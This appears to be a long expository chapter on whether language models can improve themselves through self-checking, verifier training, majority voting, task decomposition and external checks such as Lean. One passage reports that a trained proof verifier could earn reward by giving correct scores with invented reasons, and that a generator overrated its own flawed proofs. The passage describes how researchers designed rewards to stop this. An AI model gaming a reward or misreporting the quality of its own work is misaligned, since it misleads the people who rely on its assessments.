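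Size was not enough, however. Two other 70-billion-parameter models, from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, did slightly worse when they filtered their Sudoku answers. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a Sudoku still takes some reasoning, and that the pretraining data probably contained many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

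On trivia questions, the gap was almost zero for models of every size. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters was right 41% of the time on 3,610 questions that people had typed into a search engine, and no model gained even one percentage point from filtering. Song and colleagues had expected this, because recognising the right answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

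Later work by Davidson and colleagues qualifies that explanation. They taught invented facts to models from four families, at two sizes each, and tracked how well the models could produce and verify them during training. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and verification held up better than production when they were later trained on other material. But after the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, some models still accepted the old answer as well as the new one. A self-improvement loop could use facts that a model can verify but not yet produce, although those facts still have to come from the training data.

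The gains did not last longer in larger models. In Song and colleagues' repeated self-training, the gap almost closed within two or three rounds on GSM8K at every model size, and within four on the harder MATH problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell, because the models had converged on wrong answers that their own checks accepted.

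A further experiment traced this narrowing to the imperfect check. The 7-billion-parameter model could train for several rounds without narrowing when correct answers replaced its own judgement. The narrowing returned when the 72-billion-parameter model judged its answers instead. Greater scale can therefore increase how much a round of self-training recovers, but in these experiments it did not increase the number of useful rounds.

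### Checking the same answer again

A weak checker can raise accuracy further by checking more than once. In the earlier example, a checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones raises accuracy from 30% to 46%, because out of 100 answers it accepts 24 right ones and 28 wrong ones. If it checks those 52 answers again, and its new errors are independent of its earlier ones, it accepts about 19 right answers and 11 wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 63%.

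With k independent checks, where a and b are again the shares of right and wrong answers that one check accepts:

odds that an accepted answer is right = original odds × (a/b)^k

Passing five checks multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 32 and brings accuracy to 93%. But the checker rejects two thirds of the correct answers, and only about 11 of the original 100 pass all five checks. Strict checking therefore needs either many answers to start with or a way to repair the rejected ones.

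Real checks make some of the same errors, so the gain is smaller than the formula gives. Song and colleagues had models judge each of several answers 64 times and found that the larger models mostly gave the same verdict each time. Combining different methods of checking helped more than repeating one. For Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, no single method gave a gap above 2.5 points on GSM8K, but keeping only the answers that passed three different methods gave a gap of 3.7 points.

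### Five clean checks on an olympiad proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have to write complete proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for such problems that uses one language model in every role:

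1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. A separate prompt tells it to act as a grader, go through the solution step by step and report every problem without fixing any. The report distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification, where the conclusion may be true but the proof is incomplete.
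4. The model may then review the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes the check in step 3 five times. It gives up on a solution that keeps showing serious problems.

The loop had no web search, code or other tools, so it was closed in the sense used here. Huang and Yang ran it on the 2025 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and it solved five of the six with each model. They report an accuracy of about 86%, which corresponds to 36 of the 42 points.

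Their comparison figures come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests soon after the problems appear. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had two expert judges grade each anonymous proof independently because, they explain, automatic grading of proofs was not yet good enough. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the most promising one for the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% this way, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

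The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students provides a cleaner comparison, because MathArena tested Gemini 2.5 Pro both alone and inside the loop. The model scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% in the loop. Those scores would rank 92nd and third among the 434 human participants. The gain is much larger than any Huang, Chen and colleagues found when they asked GPT-4 to review its answers, and it came from better instructions and more calls, with no change to the weights.

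Better judgement may not explain all of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments) for thinking in one call. Huang and Yang say that this is too little for a typical olympiad problem and that the model almost always used it all in step 1. Step 2 gave the model up to 32,768 more, and they saw solutions improve noticeably there, before the grader had reported anything. Each later revision gave it more tokens again. The 32 attempts in the comparison also used a lot of computation, but each had to fit within a single call, so none of them could complete a proof that needed, say, 60,000 tokens of thinking.

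A comparison with 32 separate attempts can't separate the effect of judgement from that of extra thinking time. An experimenter could do so by giving the model the same number of calls and telling it to keep improving its proof, without reporting any errors. There is also little direct evidence about the grader's accuracy. Huang and Yang observed that it seldom missed a critical error and more often flagged steps that mathematicians would find acceptable, but they did not measure either rate. Even so, the loop had to stop at some point, and stopping at a correct proof takes judgement that extra thinking time alone does not supply.

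### Training a model to grade proofs

Developers can also train the checker, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. The usual reward in mathematics is for a correct final answer, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a final answer. Models trained with the usual reward often declared flawed proofs valid.

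Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. As long as its report followed the required format, the reward was:

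verifier reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

A verifier can still obtain this reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score but inventing the reasons for it. Experts therefore also graded a set of the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented reasons received little reward. The meta-verifier's average grade for reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

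The final component was a generator that writes a proof and then assesses it. At first it showed the familiar weakness, rating its own proofs as correct when the separate verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues trained it with this reward, again subject to a format check:

generator reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − proof score|) × grade of the assessment

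The verifier supplies the proof score, and the grade measures whether the assessment describes the proof's faults accurately. If a proof deserves 0, the reward is 0 when the generator rates it as perfect and up to 0.24 when the assessment is accurate. If a proof deserves 0.5, the reward is at most 0.5 when the generator rates it as perfect and up to 0.62 when the assessment is accurate. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the generator does best by finding and repairing faults before it finishes.

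Shao and colleagues trained a single model to write, check and revise proofs. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 olympiad, average proof quality rose as they allowed more revisions, up to eight attempts in all. The proofs the model scored highest were also clearly better than average. However, the verifier from the same training graded the proofs, so the results would not show mistakes it shared with the model.

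Human experts graded the contest results. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. It needed a lot of search to get these results. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 assessments or it reached 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own attempts.

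### How much the experts' labels explain

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent reports, and repeated meta-verification decided by majority whether each complaint was valid. A proof received the lowest score if enough valid reports agreed on that score, and full marks if no report contained a valid complaint. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

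Automatic labelling applies the logic of filtering to the checker itself. Many reports together give a better label than one, and training on those labels brings a single report closer to the quality of many. If one report in ten catches a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 catches it is 81%. But if no report ever catches the flaw, the procedure gives the proof full marks, and the next round of training teaches the verifier to accept the flaw.

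Models produced the labels in the last two rounds, but those models had been trained on experts' scores, as had every model that supplied a reward earlier. Training as a whole was therefore not unsupervised, and it was even further from being a closed loop.

The experts' contribution is less clear. They may have taught the model to recognise kinds of error that it would otherwise have missed, or the model may already have had most of the skill and needed the labels mainly to learn how strict to be. Huang and Yang's loop is some evidence for the second explanation, because it also solved five problems from IMO 2025 with general-purpose models and prompts alone. Those were different models, though, and their developers may have trained them on proofs. A comparison with fewer expert labels would help settle the question, but Shao and colleagues report none.

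### Learning to solve by learning to check

Training in checking can also make a model better at solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One version was rewarded for answering mathematics problems correctly, and the other only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right. Both trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size.

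The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, followed by accuracy at judging solutions that another model had written.

| Parameters | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
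| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. They also wrote much shorter solutions, using about a quarter as many tokens at 7 billion parameters. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better than training only to solve at every size, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

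Chen and colleagues emphasise that the benefit is one-way, since training a model to solve problems does little for its checking. Their figures support this for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, however, training to solve improved judgement of another model's solutions almost as much as training to check did, so the benefit may become less one-sided as models grow. They did not test larger models or tasks outside mathematics.

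Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is relevant to the blind spot Tsui found, in which models continue from a mistake in their own reply without correcting it. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked models to continue. The version trained to check reached the right answer more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve. This fits Tsui's view that models overlook such mistakes because their training contained few examples of anyone correcting them.

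The rewards came from a program that compared each answer with a known correct answer to label the model's judgement as right or wrong. The study therefore shows that checking is a useful skill to teach when correct answers are available, but not that a model could learn it from rewards based on its own opinion.

### Refinement at the 2026 olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most detailed account of what repeated checking and revision can add. The team entered a system built on NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3 Ultra in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system had no proof checker, internet access or other tools.

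In the first round, three versions of the model wrote 384 proofs of each problem. One was the general release, another had been trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, and the third had been trained on examples of both proofs and checks. The last two each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the system chose up to 16 of the best, attached critiques from the judges and asked for 192 revisions. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds in total.

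Moshkov and colleagues measured the effect of the rounds on 30 practice problems worth 210 points, graded by a jury of three other companies' models. The full system's accepted proofs scored 91 points after one round and 167 after three, and later rounds added nothing to that score. These figures exaggerate the improvement because a problem scores zero until the system accepts a proof, however good the best attempt is. When the top-ranked proof of every problem counts, revision added about 30 points, raising the score from about 158 after the first round to 188 at the end.

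These results help with the doubt about Huang and Yang's loop. Doubling the first-round attempts of the version trained by reinforcement learning, from 128 to 256, raised its score only from 135 points to 139. The same version reached 180 when it worked alone but could revise its proofs for eight rounds, so extra attempts were a poor substitute for revision. But the eight rounds used far more computation than the doubling, and each revision gave the model more room to think as well as a critique, so it is still unknown how much of the gain came from judgement.

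The researchers also measured the judges on 300 proofs, again treating the jury's verdict as correct. The last column below gives the ratio a/b.

| Judges and rule | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 judgements | 77% | 32% | 2.4 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 36% | 12% | 2.9 |
| Trained on examples, 8 of 8 | 31% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
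| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 19% | 1.1% | 17 |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 41% | 17% | 2.4 |

The general release is not much better than the hypothetical checker that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Requiring the two trained versions to agree unanimously brings the ratio to about 17, near the 20 that independent errors would give. That figure is rough because only two wrong proofs got through and the sample contained an unusually large share of difficult proofs. The judges did make some of the same mistakes as other models. On two contest problems, both the system's own verifiers and the outside jury gave substantial credit to proofs that the official graders awarded one point each.

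Requiring unanimity makes the system reject four out of five right proofs. Used as a single filter, the rule would discard most of the good work. In a refinement loop, the system can still revise a rejected proof, or submit it if nothing better appears, but a wrong proof that passes ends the search on that problem. The loop can therefore use a very strict judge, which makes a weak ability to tell right proofs from wrong ones more useful than it would be in a single check.

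In a separate test, Moshkov and colleagues used only three quick judgements per proof to decide which first-round proofs to revise, where the standard procedure allowed up to 64. For each problem that the standard loop had solved in a later round, they traced the solution back to the first-round proof it had developed from. The quick check would have discarded that proof in 44% of these problems.

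The two trained versions, which both started from the general release, also show how much the kind of training matters. Reinforcement learning on proof writing made the model stricter but hardly more discriminating, with a ratio of 2.9 against the general release's 2.4. The version trained on examples was about as strict and much more discriminating. More than half of its 414,890 examples were checks of proofs, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that practice at solving is a poor way to teach checking. Another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote those examples, so Nemotron did not learn this skill by judging its own work.

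## Gains from voting and from splitting tasks into steps

Step 3 of the argument requires only that what the loop keeps be better, on average, than what the model proposed. A loop can achieve this without checkers like those in Moshkov and colleagues' system, which read a finished proof and give a verdict. It can ask the model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, or it can split a long task into steps so small that the model rarely gets one wrong and take a vote on each. If these methods work, a model that judges its own answers poorly could still be part of a loop that does much better than a single call.

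### Counting answers instead of judging them

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. A program that draws three answers and keeps the majority is right 65% of the time, and with nine answers it is right 73% of the time. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, because the share of right answers in a large sample settles near 60%, which is more than half. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy. A majority of nine is then right 27% of the time, and accuracy approaches zero as the program draws more answers.

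When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each, a vote over many samples almost always picks the right one.

In their 2023 study of self-correction, Huang and colleagues also compared voting with debate, in which three copies of the model each answer a problem, read one another's answers and then answer again. They tested both methods with an early version of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K.

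| Responses used | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

With nine responses, the vote scored five points higher than the debate, and a second round of debate added nothing. Huang and colleagues interpret debate as a kind of vote in which the model, instead of a program, picks the winning answer. On this reading, the gain over a single answer came from combining several answers, and the criticism contributed little.

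### Where a vote stops helping

As a program draws more answers, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so its accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which that answer is right. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this limit using 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The vote was right 45% of the time and had nearly reached that level after 64 answers. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong. On those problems, its errors were scattered enough that no single wrong answer was more common than the right one.

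A rise of 18 points is large compared with what models have gained by judging their own answers. On GSM8K, voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 77% to 87%, while the Qwen-1.5 models that Song and colleagues tested gained at most about two points by filtering their answers. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that voting can recover ability that self-checking misses.

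At least one of the small model's 256 answers was right on 88% of the problems. So on many of these problems the model could produce the right answer but usually gave a particular wrong one, and drawing more answers only makes the wrong one more certain to win the vote. Recovering the right answer requires another way to recognise it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested several methods on 150 competition questions, starting from a vote over 16 responses by each of three reasoning models. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Writing and running programs corrected more errors than it introduced, though running a program provides external feedback. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16 responses, so even a perfect checker could not have selected it.

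A program can also take a vote among several verdicts on the same work. Voting removes occasional errors but reinforces those the model makes consistently. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76% to 32% on a test of checking altered mathematical solutions. If the score is a plain accuracy, voting alone cannot explain so large a fall. A model that is right 76% of the time can be wrong at least half the time on at most 48% of the questions, so something else about the procedure probably changed too. Voting did help another model, Qwen3-14B, locate errors after the researchers had trained it for the task.

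Repeating a vote adds little, because a second vote among fresh answers usually has the same winner as the first. A developer can train the model to give its majority answer straight away, but once it does so reliably, voting no longer improves its answers. Voting can therefore satisfy step 3 without supporting step 4, the claim that gains add up over rounds.

### Many weak calls, one stronger answer

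Splitting a task into steps can produce an answer that no single call to the model would give. In *Capability amplification*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed this as a way to specify what a powerful AI system should do without writing out human goals in full. One would instead define a procedure that turns a weak agent into a better one, typically by running the weak agent many times.

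In his example, an agent cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person using the agent asks how to measure solubility, and it replies that one finds how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. Two more questions give 360 grams per litre for salt and 2 kilograms per litre for sugar. The person can now conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble, without anyone having to check a finished answer. In more elaborate versions, the agents create copies of themselves, question them and share a large external memory. The script in Veedrac's paperclip story has much the same structure.

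Christiano also asked what could stop such a procedure from reaching higher levels of ability however often one repeated it. He defined an obstruction as a division of all possible agents into a weaker and a stronger group, such that the procedure never turns a member of the weaker group into an agent as good as any member of the stronger one. He gave two examples:

- **A rule that nobody can work out.** Suppose a person's brain holds a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn a value is to give the person the string at one bit per second. A procedure that lasts N seconds cannot learn the value for any string longer than N bits. Repeating the procedure does not help, because every round has the same time limit.
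- **A concept too big for any one copy.** Suppose many people have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each works for a single day, and none has ever encountered calculus. Perhaps nobody can come to understand the theory in a day, so the understanding has to be spread across many people who each hold a fragment of it.

The first example illustrates the information argument, since the loop lacks facts that it can't compute. The second is about organisation, which Christiano thought was more interesting to study. He observed that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly leave this problem unsolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could not see any concrete setup in which the whole scheme would work. He was criticising Christiano's wider plan for safe AI, which needs amplification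 to do much more than improve answers.

### A million steps without an error

Splitting a task also creates more places to fail. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

Now suppose that the program asks three times at each step and takes the majority. A step fails only if at least two of the three answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is:

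3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to 0.9997^1000, or about 74%. Five votes per step raise it to 99%.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Language models that write out the whole solution do well with up to five or six disks but fail almost completely with more. The team used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, according to Cognizant (2025), whose laboratory led the work.

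Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call. For each move, the program sampled replies until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

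If one vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival, the chance that the right reply is first to lead by k votes is:

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With a 1% error rate and a lead of three votes, about one step in a million goes wrong. A million-step task would succeed about a third of the time, and a lead of four would raise this to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

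The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Roughly 1 in 1,000 of its short replies were wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 of its replies longer than about 700 tokens. The run finished without an error. One step needed 18 votes because the model kept misidentifying the top disk on a peg, but the right move eventually won.

Before the full run, the researchers tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step was wrong both times. This rules out most errors coming from the same few steps, but some steps could still have been somewhat more error-prone than others. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce, and discarding suspicious replies removed some of these cases.

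An ordinary program of a few lines can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether a model can carry out clear instructions reliably, separately from whether it can work out what to do. Their result shows that a loop of calls can follow a known procedure for far longer than a single call can, without any call checking the whole solution.

### Hard steps that every copy gets wrong

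The 74% figure assumes that every step has the same error rate. Suppose instead that 980 of the 1,000 steps never go wrong and the other 20 go wrong half the time, always in the same way. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of completing the task is now about one in a million, and taking more votes doesn't change it. If the 20 steps went wrong slightly more than half the time, voting would lower the chance further.

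The votes can be fully independent in such a case. Bay and Yearick found that repeated runs of the same model on the same problem succeeded or failed almost independently once they allowed for the problem's difficulty. Copies of a model share errors because the same questions are hard for all of them and tend to lead them to the same wrong answer.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this pattern in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the winning strategy, used one call per move and required a lead of three votes, much as Meyerson and colleagues had done. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 76% of the time with 11 pieces of each colour, which take 143 moves, and 16% of the time with 12. With 13 pieces, which take 195 moves, it never succeeded. The model handled most moves almost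 perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a piece when copying a long row of identical ones.

Varying the context in which the model made each move recovered much of the loss. When a first set of votes disagreed, the program had the model predict the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, then combined the predictions for the current move. This raised o4-mini's success with 13 pieces from 0% to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier. An error that all copies make in one context may therefore disappear in another. However, the method still accepts a move without further work whenever the first votes all agree, even if that move is wrong.

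### Whether other models make different mistakes

The hard moves in Checkers Jumping mostly differed from model to model, which suggests that a loop could take votes from several models. How much this would help depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since a tempting wrong option would attract careful people too. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is more worrying for a loop that relies on voting.

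A formula from survey statistics translates correlation into a number of independent voters. If n voters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then:

effective number of voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Votes with an average correlation of ρ are never worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, however many there are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

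The effective number measures how much the share of votes varies, so a low number does not by itself mean that the vote is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the exact condition for a large enough majority vote to find the truth. Shared influences can make the voters less reliable, but must never bring them below an even chance of being right. Otherwise, the vote's error rate cannot fall below the share of situations in which the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

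In some fields, models often agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. However, a loop without correct answers may be unable to identify the best model.

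*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Typical correlations among human forecasters, taken from other studies, are 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

Voting across models can help when the models make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among independently trained models can select answers better than process reward models, which score each step of a solution. It says the deciding factor is whether the models' errors are independent. A self-improvement loop that uses this kind of voting also draws on knowledge the original model may lack, so its success would not show that a single model can improve alone.

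### Tasks without a known division

Voting on steps also requires knowing what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for the Towers of Hanoi, and they describe finding good ways to split a task as an open problem. In a preliminary experiment, they had GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into parts by itself. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on which proposal to use, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

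In that system, the voters read proposals and choose between them, so the model is judging again, although it judges a small plan instead of a finished solution. Multiplication is also a favourable case, because the training data must contain many explanations of how to break it into parts. Most research problems have no such guide, and splitting a task badly can make it impossible even if the model then carries out every step correctly.

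Voting is also harder to use for plans, proofs and long programs, because two good ones rarely match. If ten calls give ten different business plans, each plan gets one vote. A program can ask the model which plans are equivalent, or which is best, but the result then depends on the model's judgement. Christiano expected the abilities to judge and to produce solutions to be closely linked. He thought evaluating an expert's argument only seems easier than solving a problem from scratch, because a group that can evaluate arguments finds it much easier to create them together.

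## The case that working agents get their feedback from outside

Many agents already get the outside feedback that votes and self-checks are meant to replace. A coding agent runs the program it has just written and reads the error message. Other agents query a database, carry out an experiment or submit a proof to a proof checker. On this view, the results on closed loops measure a handicap that working agents do not share. Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 review its answers without any tools, and few developers would build an agent that way. In Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-4 did better when a correct program judged its answers than when it checked them itself, which fits this view.

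How far this answers the sceptic depends on whether the feedback stays reliable as the model improves, whether it arrives during the model's search or only afterwards, and how the model uses it.

### A check that does not weaken as the model improves

When a model checks its own work, the check becomes partly less effective as the model improves, because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. A proof checker does not have this problem. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer test each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The test catches subtle errors as reliably as crude ones, so a more capable author is no more likely to get a false proof past it.

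The difference matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A checker that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in a thousand would pass about a thousand wrong answers for each right one, so an answer it passed would almost certainly be wrong. An exact checker passes only right answers, so the program can stop at the first answer that passes, and about 700,000 independent attempts give an even chance of success.

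Other kinds of outside feedback are less durable. A test suite covers only the inputs its author thought of. As a model gets better at programming, it stops making the mistakes that the tests catch, and the remaining bugs are the ones the tests miss. An experiment measures the real quantity, but the measurement is noisy and takes time and money.

Even a proof checker checks only the statement it is given. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude of Valiant's conjecture, which holds that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. The permanent is defined almost like the determinant. The proof passed Lean and a second, independently written checker. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic's documentation notes that Lean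 checks the statements in the formal files, which does not automatically establish that they capture everything in the paper. Comparing those statements with the paper still takes judgement, though much less than checking a 70-page argument.

### Training without human answers

A loop can receive outside feedback without human labels. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a loop around integration problems in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*. Finding the integral of a function can be hard, but it is easy to test a proposed answer by differentiating it and checking whether the result matches the original function.

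One copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, acted as the setter and invented integration problems together with their solutions. SymPy, an ordinary algebra program, differentiated each solution and rejected the pair if the result did not match the problem. Another copy, the solver, then attempted the problems that remained. The setter's reward was:

setter reward = 1 − solver's accuracy, if SymPy accepts the pair; otherwise 0

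The setter therefore earned the most reward by inventing valid but hard problems. Without SymPy, it could have earned the full reward by posing problems that have no answer. People supplied a small set of textbook problems and some examples to start from, but no answers to the new problems. The table shows how often the solver got competition-level integrals right in one attempt, alongside results for R-Zero, a self-play method in which the models set their own rewards with no outside check.

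| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with SymPy | 28.8% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| R-Zero | 28.8% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 30.5% |

The loop with SymPy was still improving in round 3, whereas R-Zero peaked after one round and then declined. SymPy's exact check prevented such a decline, but the gains still shrank from 17 points to 4 and then 1, and ordinary reinforcement learning without self-play reached 38.8%. An inexact check can evidently be useful in training too. When Lai and colleagues replaced SymPy with a language model acting as judge and trained on general mathematics, average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 69.0%.

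### Where the check entered in the mathematics of 2026

AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026, and Lean confirmed a large share of the proofs. Those checks could have helped find the proofs only if they ran during the search, because a later check can only certify a finished proof. Their timing therefore determines whether these results are, as often assumed, the best evidence that outside feedback helps.

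The checker was clearly part of the work when Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. The run took about eleven days, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* charts the running total of theorems proved. A model writing in Lean can check at each stage whether the latest piece of the proof holds. However, mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the task was to make an existing argument fully explicit.

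Claude also had outside feedback while it looked for a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still open. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, called its zeros. In Anthropic's account from August 2026, the model first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second session, about 60 copies worked for a day and a half, ran 2,400 shell commands, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, and found a new lower bound. Numerical checks can expose a false claim early, although they can't prove a true one. The copies also refereed one another's work and re-proved the result from scratch, but those checks came from the model itself.

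Lean was used later in the work on algorithms for 3-SAT, the version of Boolean satisfiability in which each condition, or clause, involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 held that the work needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation on 26 October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) has since shown how a weaker hypothesis can support similar results about which problems are hard. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and the Lean check came the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

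Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic dates its own core algorithm to the same day and says an internal Claude model found it without human input. The paper came with Lean files, which certify the finished argument. Even without human input, the model may have got outside feedback by running programs or checking parts of the proof as it worked.

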